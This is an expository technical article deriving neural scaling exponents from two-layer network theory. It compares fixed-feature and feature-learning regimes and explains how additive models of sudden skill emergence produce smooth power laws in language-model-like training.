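# Feature learning in two-layer networks as a theory of neural scaling exponents, and how far it matches language-model training

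## What are scaling exponents, and why study two-layer networks to explain them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text, and its loss is high when it gives the true next token a low probability. Experiments since about 2017 have found that the loss falls as a power of the network's size and of the amount of training data. Researchers call this relationship a neural scaling law, and they call the powers scaling exponents. AI companies use these laws to plan large training runs, but there is no general explanation for the exponents' values. Since 2024, theorists have derived exponents mathematically for much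 simpler networks, which have a single hidden layer and change their internal features as they train.

### The law and its exponents

A widely used form of the law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the final losses of language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know the next word of a text for certain. The term A/N^a is the loss added by using a finite network, which falls short of the ideal even after perfect training. B/D^b is the loss added by training for finitely many steps on a finite sample of text. The rest of the loss above E, L − E, is called the reducible loss.

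Suppose data are so plentiful that the last term hardly matters. Then L − E = A/N^a, and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log N. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line with slope −a. Changing A slides the line up or down; only the exponent tilts it. (The floor has to come off first. A plot of L itself bends and flattens as it nears E, so a bad estimate of E gives a bad estimate of the slope.)

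Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much of a resource is needed to lower the loss. With an exponent q, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/q) times as much of the resource, which is about ten times as much for q = 0.3 and three times as much for q = 0.6. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes roughly 2,150 times as much for q = 0.3 and 46 times as much for q = 0.6. Language models are closer to q = 0.3. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives fitted exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens.

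Compute, the total arithmetic spent on training, has an exponent too. Hoffmann and colleagues approximate it as C ≈ 6ND operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger network means a shorter training run. The compute-optimal split between N and D gives the lowest loss, and it keeps the two reducible terms in a constant ratio. N then grows as C^(b/(a+b)), D grows as C^(a/(a+b)), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). If a and b are both 0.3, the compute exponent is 0.15, and halving the reducible loss takes ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so a hundred times the compute. If both are 0.6, halving the reducible loss takes ten times the compute.

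Four exponents recur in the theory: q_m for network width, q_t for training time, q_n for the number of samples and q_C for compute. For each, a larger value means faster improvement.

### Two-layer networks, teachers and students

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and passes it through one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron i holds a weight vector w_i, also d numbers long. It computes the weighted sum w_i·x and applies a fixed curve σ, the activation function, for example the "rectified linear" function (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. The output adds up the neurons with weights u_i:

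f(x) = u_1 σ(w_1·x) + u_2 σ(w_2·x) + … + u_m σ(w_m·x)

Each w_i is a direction in input space, and the neuron responds to how far the input lies along it. The network has m(d + 1) parameters, so for a fixed input length, the exponents for width and parameter count are equal.

Studying learning mathematically requires a task with a known answer. In the teacher-student set-up, a second two-layer network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs, usually lists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The student is the network trained to reproduce the teacher's function from these inputs and labels. A feature in these models is one teacher neuron, meaning one input direction v_k on which the labels depend. The loss is the squared error, the average of (y(x) − f(x))² over all inputs, where y(x) is the teacher's output and f(x) is the student's. Because the theorist knows the teacher's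 directions, they can check at any moment whether a student neuron has aligned with one of them. The overlap measures this alignment. For vectors of length one, it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle.

The usual training method is online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD). Each step draws a new input, computes the student's error on it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error fastest. It then discards the example, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. Because no example is reused, the steps follow, on average, the slope of the true loss over all possible inputs. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) adopts the method for this reason. Online SGD also resembles language-model training in how little it reuses data. Zhou,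 Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, point out that language models use most of their training text only once or twice, while image classifiers see the same pictures repeatedly.

When the steps are very small, the randomness of single examples averages out and the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w), always moving in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. Most derivations solve gradient flow first and then show that online SGD stays close to it.

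### Neurons that turn and neurons that stay

In a simple example, inputs have two coordinates and the label depends only on the first, so the teacher has one neuron, which points along the horizontal axis. A student neuron starts at 60 degrees to that axis, which gives it an overlap of 0.5 with the teacher. In the feature-learning regime, also called rich, the neuron turns to 30 degrees, then 10, then zero, until it copies the teacher by itself. In the fixed-feature regime, also called lazy, the neuron stays very close to 60 degrees, and the loss falls because the network finds a combination of many such neurons, at angles such as 15, 75 and 140 degrees, whose sum approximates the right answer.

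With two coordinates the difference matters little, because some neuron will start near any direction. With a hundred coordinates, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with the right one, so practically no neuron starts close to it. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, ran this comparison with a three-neuron teacher. In two dimensions, the student's neurons moved to the teacher's directions when the initial weights were small. When the initial weights were large, the neurons hardly moved, but the training loss still fell nearly to zero. In a hundred dimensions, the error on new inputs grew with the size of the initial weights.

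The regime depends mostly on scale. If a large number multiplies the network's output, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, and the network fits its data without any neuron having to turn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduced both behaviours in the same 200-neuron network. The neurons turned when this multiplier was 0.1 and stayed in place when it was 30. Width has a similar effect. In a very wide network, dividing the output by the square root of the width leads to fixed features, while dividing by the width itself makes the neurons move.

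The fixed-feature regime was the first to yield a theory of exponents, because there the network is effectively linear in its weights. Its training is determined by the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on another and stays fixed throughout training. Any target function can be split into the kernel's modes, which the network learns at speeds proportional to their eigenvalues λ_k. Two exponents then summarise a task. The capacity exponent α describes how fast the eigenvalues decay, λ_k ∝ k^(−α). The source exponent β describes how much of the target lies in the slow modes, with the target's power beyond mode k falling as k^(−αβ). A task with β below 1 counts as hard.

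There are good reasons to doubt that real networks work this way. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks did worse when trained in the lazy regime, in some cases no better than classical linear methods. Language models learn internal features for grammar and meaning during training, so a theory of their exponents has to allow features to change. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, conclude that fixed-kernel theories offer limited guidance on how such models improve with data.

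### Why the theory starts with two layers

A network needs at least two layers to learn features. Without a hidden layer, its output is a weighted sum of the raw inputs, so it has no internal features to adapt. With one hidden layer, training has to choose the input directions that the hidden units respond to, as well as the weights that combine the units' outputs.

The other reason to study two-layer networks is that the mathematics can sometimes be done exactly. For Gaussian inputs, the average loss depends on the hidden weights only through the overlaps between student and teacher neurons and among the student's own neurons. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that under online SGD these overlaps follow a closed set of ordinary differential equations when the inputs are long. Physicists had derived the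 equations heuristically in the 1990s. In one of the paper's examples, with inputs of 784 numbers and four neurons each in teacher and student, the student's first layer has 3,136 weights, but 16 teacher-student overlaps and 10 student-student overlaps are enough to describe it. The solution of the equations closely matched a single simulated training run. It also showed how features emerge. For a long stretch, every student neuron overlaps about equally with every teacher neuron and the loss plateaus. Then each student neuron aligns with one teacher neuron and the loss drops sharply.

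"Exactly" needs a qualification. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the width, and a scaling law only appears when there are many features, so the number of equations grows without limit in the regime of interest. Theorists usually handle this by choosing special cases in which the equations separate or have a closed solution. Zhou and colleagues instead follow the statistical distribution of the overlaps, which gives a few simple equations for early training. They too find no small closed system once individual neurons begin to align with features, but they can still predict when this alignment begins. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of this kind to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which provides intuition about harder cases, and they concede that the nonlinear models do not yet fit into a single framework.

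Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) simplify further in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*. They study a two-layer network without a nonlinear activation, working with the modes of the initial kernel. Feature learning there means only that the kernel changes during training. This is a weaker requirement than a neuron turning towards a teacher's direction, but it allows a direct comparison with the fixed-feature regime.

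### The power-law assumption

A teacher with a handful of equally strong features gives a loss curve with a few steps in it. To get a power law, most of the two-layer theories assume one in the task, giving the k-th strongest feature a weight proportional to k^(−s), where s is the strength exponent. With s = 1 the strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Squared error depends on the square of the strength, so missing the second feature adds a quarter as much error as missing the first. In an endless list of features, the ten strongest account for about 94 per cent of the total squared strength when s = 1, but only 76 per cent when s = 0.75, which leaves far more in the long tail of weaker features. Most papers require s to exceed 1/2, since otherwise the squared strengths have no finite sum. The theories then derive the exponents of the loss from s.

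*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for activation functions that produce long plateaus, and *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) makes it for networks that square their inputs. Both papers analyze online SGD. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption to derive the error left after full training on a fixed, noisy data set. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) and *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) study the lowest error that any method could reach from a given number of samples.

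The assumption has a precedent in signal processing. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues note that the coefficients of natural signals, sorted by size, often decay as a power law. Whether the "features" of written language do the same is a separate question, and the answer matters for applying the theory to language models.

The papers share the assumption but not the letters. β alone has five meanings in the works below.

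| Work | Its letter for s | Its other letters, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | β | P: number of teacher neurons |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | α | β, γ: growth of teacher and student width with input length |
| Defilippis and colleagues (2025) | γ | λ: strength of the penalty on large weights |
| Defilippis and colleagues (2026) | γ | α: number of samples divided by input length |
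| *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* | β | k: number of teacher neurons |
| Bordelon and colleagues | none | α, β: capacity and source exponents, as above; γ: speed of feature learning; r_t, r_N: q_t and the exponent for model size |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | none | γ: entropy exponent h (fall of next-token uncertainty with context length); β: correlation exponent c (fall of token correlations with distance); α_D: q_n |
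| Hoffmann and colleagues | none | α, β: the exponents a and b |

### What a successful theory would have to do

Choosing s to match a measured slope explains little, because some value of s will usually fit and that value is itself unexplained. A somewhat better test is whether the s fitted to the way loss falls with width also gives the right exponent for training time. A more demanding test, which Simon and colleagues call decisive, is to predict the exponents in advance from properties of the data, the network and the training method. They wrote in April 2026 that no framework could do this reliably across realistic settings.

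Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest for language, without using a two-layer model. They measured h and c on two collections of text and predicted that the loss should fall with the amount of data at the rate q_n = h/(2c), a formula with no adjustable constants. The prediction agreed well with the losses of small language models trained from scratch on the same texts. The measurement of h does depend on neural networks, because uncertainty over long contexts can't be counted directly. They estimated h from the losses of trained models at different context lengths, and checked that different architectures gave consistent values. For a two-layer theory, the corresponding step would be to measure s in real data without using the loss curve it is meant to explain.

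## Does learning features change the exponent, compared with keeping them fixed?

Learning features raises the scaling exponent for training time when the task is hard for the network's initial kernel, and leaves it unchanged when the task is easy. This is the main result of Bordelon and colleagues, who study a two-layer linear network with either fixed or learned features. The exponent for model size is the same whether features are fixed or learned. The derivation begins with fixed features because most of it also applies when features are learned.

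### Capacity and source

The initial kernel's k-th mode, ψ_k(x), is scaled so that its average square over the inputs equals the eigenvalue λ_k. The target is y(x) = w*_1 ψ_1(x) + w*_2 ψ_2(x) + …. Because the modes are uncorrelated, the target's average square is the sum of λ_k (w*_k)² over all k, and each term is the target's power in that mode. As before, λ_k ∝ k^(−α), where α is the capacity exponent, and the target's total power in modes beyond k falls as k^(−αβ), where β is the source exponent.

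Here α has to exceed 1, or the eigenvalues would have no finite sum. The power in mode k alone falls as k^(−αβ−1). (If every mode counts as one feature, the strength exponent is s = (αβ + 1)/2.)

Dividing the power by the eigenvalue gives squared coefficients (w*_k)² ∝ k^(−α(β−1)−1). Their sum is finite only if β is above 1, which is why β = 1 is the boundary between hard and easy tasks. The sum is the target's squared norm in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and it measures how large the weights must be to represent the target exactly. When β is below 1, the sum is infinite, and the network can still approximate the target as closely as one likes, but only with weights that grow without limit.

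Much of the older theory of kernel methods assumes a finite norm, but Bordelon and colleagues think β below 1 is more typical of real data. For a convolutional network trained on an enlarged version of the CIFAR image dataset, they measured an α of about 2 and a β of about 0.075, which indicates a very hard task.

### Fixed features, mode by mode

With frozen features and gradient flow, the modes of a very wide network do not interact. Let v_k(t) be the part of the coefficient w*_k that the network has not yet learned. It obeys dv_k/dt = −λ_k v_k, so v_k(t) = w*_k e^(−λ_k t), and the loss is the sum over all modes

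L(t) = Σ λ_k (w*_k)² e^(−2λ_k t)

The exponential stays near 1 until λ_k t reaches about 1, then drops quickly towards zero. Mode k therefore takes about 1/λ_k to learn, a time that grows as k^α. By time t the network has learned the modes up to k* ∝ t^(1/α) and very little of the rest. The remaining loss is the power in the modes beyond k*, which scales as (t^(1/α))^(−αβ) = t^(−β). The α cancels, so q_t = β.

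If α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, doubling the number of learned modes takes 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times as long and divides the loss by 2^0.75 ≈ 1.7. Since 2^0.75 is the square root of 2^1.5, the loss falls with training time with an exponent of 0.5.

Before this model, Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021) derived a power law in training time for linearised networks in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*. Its exponent depends only on the dimension of the data, the smoothness of the activation function and the class of target function.

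To derive the size law, *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) models a finite network as having N features, each a random mixture of the infinitely wide network's modes, and trains only the weights on these features. N weights can fit roughly N coefficients, starting with those of the modes with the largest eigenvalues. After unlimited training, the loss is the target's power in the modes beyond N, which scales as N^(−αβ).

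A more careful calculation confirms this for hard tasks. On average over the random mixtures, a fraction 1/(1 + λ_k r) of coefficient k stays unlearned for ever. The number r solves N = Σ λ_k r/(1 + λ_k r), which for power-law eigenvalues gives r ∝ N^α. Modes far beyond N keep nearly all of their error and contribute N^(−αβ). A mode well below N keeps a fraction of about (k/N)^α. Squaring these fractions, weighting them by the power and adding them up gives

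N^(−2α) × (sum of k^(2α−αβ−1) for k up to N)

If β is below 2, the terms near k = N dominate the sum and the result is again N^(−αβ). If β is above 2, the first few modes dominate and the result is N^(−2α). The size law is therefore N^(−α min(2,β)).

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed essentially the same model but found a different law for easy tasks, which in the notation used here is N^(−α min(1,β)). The two laws agree when β is below 1. They differ above 1 because the law given earlier was derived by squaring average fractions. In their discussion of ensembles, Bordelon and colleagues show that the sum of these squares is the error of the combined output of infinitely many networks, each with its own random mixtures. A single network has an extra error from its particular mixtures. When β is above 1, this extra error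 is the larger one and falls only as N^(−α), so min(1,β) is the right form for a single network. The compute-optimal exponents below are the same under either law.

Data can limit the loss too. If the network trains to convergence on a fixed set of n noiseless examples, n limits the loss in the same way as N, and the data exponent on a hard task is αβ. Online SGD has no separate data limit because every step uses new examples, so its data exponent is the time exponent β. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the two data exponents are 0.75 and 0.5. They differ because the time needed to learn mode k grows as k^α, while the number of features or examples needed grows only as k.

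### The complete fixed-feature law

Networks of finite size, trained on small batches, add two more terms. Leaving out constant factors, the loss after t steps with learning rate η and B examples per step is

L ≈ t^(−β) + N^(−α min(2,β)) + (1/N) t^(−(1−1/α)) + (η/B) t^(−(2−1/α))

The third term comes from the random mixing, which spreads a small part of the strongest modes over many slow directions, so training removes this part of the error slowly. The last term is the noise of SGD. Paquette and colleagues describe the loss of online SGD as the loss of plain gradient descent plus the effect of earlier noise. Each step adds noise in proportion to the current loss, and later steps gradually remove it. The resulting equation closely reproduces the simulated loss curves.

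On hard tasks, neither extra term affects the compute-optimal exponent. The noise term falls with exponent 2 − 1/α, which is above 1 and therefore above β. The optimal split of compute C = Nt then balances t^(−β) against N^(−αβ), which requires t ∝ N^α. Compute therefore scales as C ∝ N^(1+α), and the loss falls as C^(−αβ/(1+α)). In the example, this gives q_C = 0.75/2.5 = 0.30, with training time growing as C^0.6 and model size as C^0.4.

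On easy tasks, where β lies between 1 and 2 − 1/α, the third term dominates before the network reaches its size limit. Paquette and colleagues show that it is always better to spend compute on a larger model than on training through this term. Above 2 − 1/α the task is "super-easy", and SGD noise slows the approach to the stage where the third term dominates. They also cover α below 1, which accounts for the other phases in their title.

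In one set of their simulations, the measured compute exponent was 0.648 and the predicted value was 0.643. But they warn that some measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one high-end GPU. The slope of a straight line on a log-log plot may therefore not be the final exponent, even in a model this simple.

Several other groups have studied the fixed-feature case. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives scaling laws for linear models. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) covers limited data, limited features and SGD noise in a single derivation, and recovers both of the 2024 analyses from it.

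Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, add weight decay and a constant source of random noise to training on a fixed data set. (Their β is an inverse temperature, the inverse of the noise strength.) Their student has exactly the teacher's features, without random mixing. They find that the modes are less independent than in the formula e^(−λ_k t). Because the data set is a finite random sample, each mode's speed depends on its own past through a memory function that all modes share, and slowly learned modes slow the others down. The formula therefore gives a limit on how fast the systematic part of the error can fall. The injected noise builds up in the weights, so the test loss falls to a minimum and then rises. The best stopping time is inversely proportional to the noise temperature and does not depend on the number of samples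 or features.

All of this work keeps the features fixed. When Bordelon and colleagues froze the features of their CIFAR network, its compute exponent was close to the predicted 0.05. When the same network could learn features, it improved noticeably faster with compute, which led them to the next model.

### Letting the features move

The new model, which Bordelon and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, keeps the modes and the random mixing matrix A but trains A as well. The output is

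f(x, t) = (1/N) w(t)·A(t)ψ(x)

where ψ(x) is the list of all modes, A(t) is the hidden layer with N rows, and w(t) holds the N output weights. Let v(t) = w* − (1/N) A(t)ᵀw(t) be the list of unlearned coefficients, and let Λ_B be the covariance of the modes in the current batch, whose average is the diagonal matrix Λ of eigenvalues. Each training step makes two changes:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η A(t) Λ_B v(t)

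A(t+1) = A(t) + ηγ w(t) v(t)ᵀ Λ_B Π, with Π = (1/N) A(0)ᵀA(0)

The update of w is ordinary gradient descent with the current features. The update of A moves the features in the direction that reduces the error, at a speed set by γ. When γ = 0, the features never move, so the model reduces to the fixed-feature one.

The matrix Π keeps the model's size relevant. Without it, a linear network could represent any target with a single hidden unit by aligning that unit's weight vector with w*, so there would be no size law to study. Multiplying by Π confines every update of A to the space that the N initial features span. Freezing the random matrix A(0), inserting a trainable N × N layer between it and the output, and running ordinary gradient descent on that layer and the output weights gives the same dynamics.

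### Why the kernel keeps growing on hard tasks

In a very wide network with large batches, the effects of finite N and of SGD noise disappear, and the two updates combine into one equation for the unlearned coefficients:

dv/dt = −M(t) Λ v, with M(t) = (1/N) A(t)ᵀA(t) + (γ/N) |w(t)|² I

Here I is the identity matrix. The term with AᵀA comes from training the output weights, and the term with |w|² comes from moving the features. The gradient for the hidden layer passes through the output weights, so larger output weights make the hidden layer learn faster.

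At the start M is the identity, as in the fixed-feature model. During training, AᵀA gains a strong component along the target, which aligns the kernel with the task. The term γ|w|²/N also grows, which speeds up every mode by the same factor. Bordelon and colleagues show that this common factor sets the late-time exponent and that the alignment contributes less. To a good approximation, then, dv_k/dt = −λ_k g(t) v_k with g(t) = 1 + γ|w(t)|²/N, and the exponent depends on how fast g grows.

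1. The output weights grow only while there is something left to learn. The rate of change of |w|²/N is 2 Σ λ_k (w*_k − v_k) v_k. A mode adds little to this sum before training reaches it (w*_k − v_k is near zero) or after training has finished with it (v_k is near zero). The modes in between have a total power of the same order as the loss, so g grows at a rate of about γL(t).

2. Suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ), with χ still unknown but below 1. Adding up the growth over time gives g(t) ∝ γt^(1−χ), so the kernel grows without limit.

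3. The decay of mode k depends on its total training so far, λ_k times the integral of g. Up to constants, this is λ_k (t + γt^(2−χ)). At late times the second part dominates.

4. The network has learned mode k once this total reaches about 1. Since λ_k ∝ k^(−α), the modes learned by time t extend to k* ∝ t^((2−χ)/α), further than the t^(1/α) of fixed features.

5. The loss is the power beyond k*, namely k*^(−αβ) = t^(−β(2−χ)).

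The exponent at the end has to equal the χ assumed in step 2, so χ = β(2 − χ), and therefore

χ = 2β/(1 + β)

This is below 1 exactly when β is below 1, so the assumption in step 2 holds for hard tasks. For β above 1, the loss falls fast enough for its sum over time to be finite. The output weights then settle at a finite size and g levels off at a constant. A constant speed-up does not change the exponent, so q_t remains β. The formula q_t = β max(1, 2/(1+β)) covers both cases.

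Successive approximation gives the same value. It starts with the fixed-feature exponent β, uses it to estimate how fast the kernel grows, computes a new exponent from that growth, and repeats. For β = 0.5, the first five estimates are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688 and 0.656, which alternate below and above 2/3 as they converge to it.

The speed γ affects when the better exponent appears, but not its value. The loss follows t^(−β) until a time of about γ^(−1/(1−χ)) and then follows γ^(−β) t^(−χ). With β = 0.5, the switch comes at about γ^(−3), which is 8 for γ = 0.5 and 1,000 for γ = 0.1, with time measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate. The switch comes much later as β approaches 1. At β = 0.9 it comes at about γ^(−19), which is 10^19 for γ = 0.1, so a network with that γ would never show the better exponent in practice.

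Bordelon and colleagues checked the mechanism as well as the result. They solved the full equations of the infinitely wide model numerically for β = 0.4, and the loss followed the new exponent of 0.57 instead of the old 0.4. They also trained two-layer linear networks without Π. On easy tasks |w|² levelled off, and on hard tasks it kept growing at a rate close to t^(1−χ).

Feature learning in this model is limited. If only the common factor g matters, then under gradient flow the network behaves at late times like a fixed-feature network with a steadily rising learning rate. The better exponent does not come from neurons turning toward the right directions, which is how features are learned in the teacher-student examples.

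### Compute-optimal exponents

Learning the features also multiplies the time exponents of the two extra terms in the fixed-feature law by max(1, 2/(1+β)). Only the size term is unchanged. Minimising the loss at fixed compute C = Nt then gives the following values of q_C.

| Task | Range of β | Features fixed | Features learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | β < 1 | αβ/(α+1) | 2αβ/(α(1+β)+2) |
| Easy | 1 < β < 2 − 1/α | αβ/(αβ+1) | αβ/(αβ+1) |
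| Super-easy | β > 2 − 1/α | 1 − 1/(2α) | 1 − 1/(2α) |

The fixed-feature column agrees with the exponents of Paquette and colleagues after a change of notation. If α′ and β′ are their parameters, then the capacity exponent used here is α = 2α′, and β satisfies αβ = 2α′ + 2β′ − 1. Neighbouring formulas also agree at their shared boundaries. At β = 1, for instance, they all equal α/(α+1).

In the running example, with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the time exponent rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes 100 times as much training with fixed features and about 32 times as much with learned ones. These figures are for a very wide network, where size does not limit the loss. The size exponent is 0.75 in both cases, and balancing t^(−0.67) against N^(−0.75) gives

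q_C = (0.67 × 0.75)/(0.67 + 0.75) ≈ 0.35

compared with 0.30 for fixed features. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth now takes about 680 times the compute instead of 2,150. The best split shifts as well. Model size should grow as C^0.47 instead of C^0.40, because training has become faster and the limit from size matters sooner.

### How close is "nearly doubling"?

Bordelon and colleagues summarise their result as nearly doubling the exponent for hard tasks. For training time, the ratio of the new exponent to the old one is 2/(1+β), which approaches 2 only as β approaches zero. For compute the gain is smaller, because the size exponent does not improve and the optimal split has to serve both. The ratio there is 2(α+1)/(α(1+β)+2). Even at β = 0 this is only 2(α+1)/(α+2), or 1.43 for α = 1.5, and it approaches 2 only if α is also very large. These are the values for α = 1.5:

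| β | Time exponent, fixed → learned | Ratio | Compute exponent, fixed → learned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 1.82 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 → 0.46 | 1.54 | 0.18 → 0.23 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 1.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.48 → 0.51 | 1.06 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 1.00 |

The ratio is largest where the exponent is smallest. The absolute increase in the time exponent peaks at about 0.17, near β = 0.41.

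On a very hard task, even a small rise in the exponent can greatly reduce the training needed. For the CIFAR network, with α near 2 and β near 0.075, the formulas raise the time exponent from 0.075 to 0.14. Halving the loss would take about 140 times as much training instead of about 10,000 times. The compute exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.07. Real networks follow the new time exponent in several experiments, although the CIFAR network eventually improved faster than the formulas predict.

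### Limits of the model

The features in this model remain combinations of the N initial ones, so training can strengthen or weaken them but cannot add a direction that the initial features lack. In a nonlinear network, a neuron whose weights change direction can respond to the input in a way that no weighted sum of the initial neurons reproduces exactly. Bordelon and colleagues suggest dropping the model's restriction as one way to account for the faster improvement on CIFAR.

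In this theory, learning features also cannot improve the size exponent. The initial features determine which part of the target a network with N features can represent, and moving the features within their own span does not change that part. So the theory cannot explain a network whose loss falls faster with size than its initial kernel allows. The exponent for repeated training on a fixed data set does not improve either.

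The derivation of χ is also heuristic. The model's full equations rest on standard methods from statistical physics and match simulations well, but the exponents come from further approximations: dropping a term of order γ, keeping only the common growth factor, and replacing the loss with a sum of pure power laws without their constants. The published algebra also gives two different base exponents for the noise term, 2 − 1/α in the main text and 1 − 1/α in an appendix. With the appendix's value, SGD noise would dominate the running example at late times. The main text's value is very probably right, because it agrees with the fixed-feature analysis of Paquette and colleagues.

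## How can many sudden learning steps add up to a smooth power law?

When a network learns a single feature from random inputs, its loss typically stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. This curve looks nothing like a power law, yet the total loss on a rich task falls smoothly. The usual explanation is that a rich task has many features of very unequal strength, which the network learns at widely spread times, so the sum of the drops looks smooth.

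### The additive model

An additive model describes the target as a sum of many separate tasks, each of which the network learns abruptly at its own time. The loss curve then depends on the size of each drop and on when it comes. With strengths k^(−s) and squared error, learning feature k lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−2s). Once the network has learned the K strongest features, the remaining loss is the sum of all the later drops, which an integral approximates well:

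Σ k^(−2s) over k > K ≈ ∫ x^(−2s) dx from K to infinity = K^(1−2s)/(2s−1)

If the time needed to learn feature k grows as k^τ, then by time t the network has learned the features up to K ∝ t^(1/τ), so the loss falls as t^(−(2s−1)/τ).

The steps become invisible because each feature removes a smaller share of the remaining loss than the one before, about (2s−1)/k for feature k. For s = 0.8, that is 6 per cent for the tenth feature and 0.6 per cent for the hundredth. The waiting time between one feature and the next also shrinks relative to the time already elapsed, as τ/k. On a log-log plot, the steps therefore get both shorter and narrower, while the ratio of their height to their width stays at (2s−1)/τ, which is the slope of the line.

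The fixed-feature model of Bordelon and colleagues follows the same rule, with τ = α and 2s − 1 = αβ. For a network that learns features, a theory has to derive τ from the training dynamics and show that learning one feature does not disturb the others.

### A solvable case: parity tasks

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) develops an additive model for multitask sparse parity, a task that originated with the quantization model of language-model skills. Each input is a string of bits, and the first few, the control bits, specify one of several skills. Each skill has its own hidden positions among the remaining bits (three in the experiments), and the label indicates whether the number of ones in those positions is even or odd. Knowing only two of the three bits gives no information about the label. Skill k appears in a share of the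 examples proportional to k^(−2s), so some skills are far more common than others. (The paper writes 2s as α + 1.) All skills matter equally when they appear, so a skill's frequency alone determines how much it adds to the loss.

In the solvable model the correct answer for each skill is available from the start, and the model only has to switch it on by raising the product R_k of two trainable weights from nearly 0 to 1. Under gradient flow, and leaving out a constant,

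dR_k/dt = p_k R_k (1 − R_k)

where p_k is the skill's frequency. Growth is slow at first because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both start small. The result is an S-shaped curve with a waiting time proportional to 1/p_k, so τ = 2s and q_t = (2s−1)/(2s). A model with room for N skills can never learn the rest, which gives a size exponent of 2s − 1. The best use of compute is to train just long enough to learn the last skill that fits, and this gives q_C = (2s−1)/(2s+1). The data exponent equals the time exponent, because a skill with frequency k^(−2s) first turns up after about k^(2s) examples.

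A real network has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on one skill and found that it learned about 22 times more slowly than the model. With this one constant fixed, the model gave good predictions of when each of five skills would emerge in a network trained on all five with s = 0.8. The fifth skill takes about 13 times as long as the first under the formula. The same kind of calibration worked for data, with about 800 examples needed per skill, and for width, with about four hidden neurons per skill, although the width results varied a lot between runs. The skills also appeared at times proportional to k^(2s) in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models.

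Five skills are too few to produce a power law in the total loss, so the network experiments test the timing of the steps but not the exponents. The task is also easier than a teacher-student set-up, where every input activates every teacher neuron at once. Here the control bits make each example involve exactly one skill, so the skills have little opportunity to interfere.

### Why a single neuron waits and then jumps

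Ren and colleagues proved that the additive picture holds in that harder setting. The inputs are the usual d-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The teacher has P neurons with orthogonal directions v_k and strengths a_k ∝ k^(−s), and the student has m neurons. Each student neuron's output weight equals the squared length of its weight vector, so the vector's direction determines what the neuron responds to and its length determines how much it contributes. Training changes the direction and length together.

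The length of the plateau depends on the activation function's information exponent, which is the lowest nonzero degree among the Hermite polynomials it contains. Any reasonable activation function is a sum of these polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for a Gaussian variable z. The first is z, the second is proportional to z² − 1, and the fourth is proportional to z⁴ − 6z² + 3. If a student direction and a teacher direction have overlap u, the correlation between the degree-j parts of their responses is u^j.

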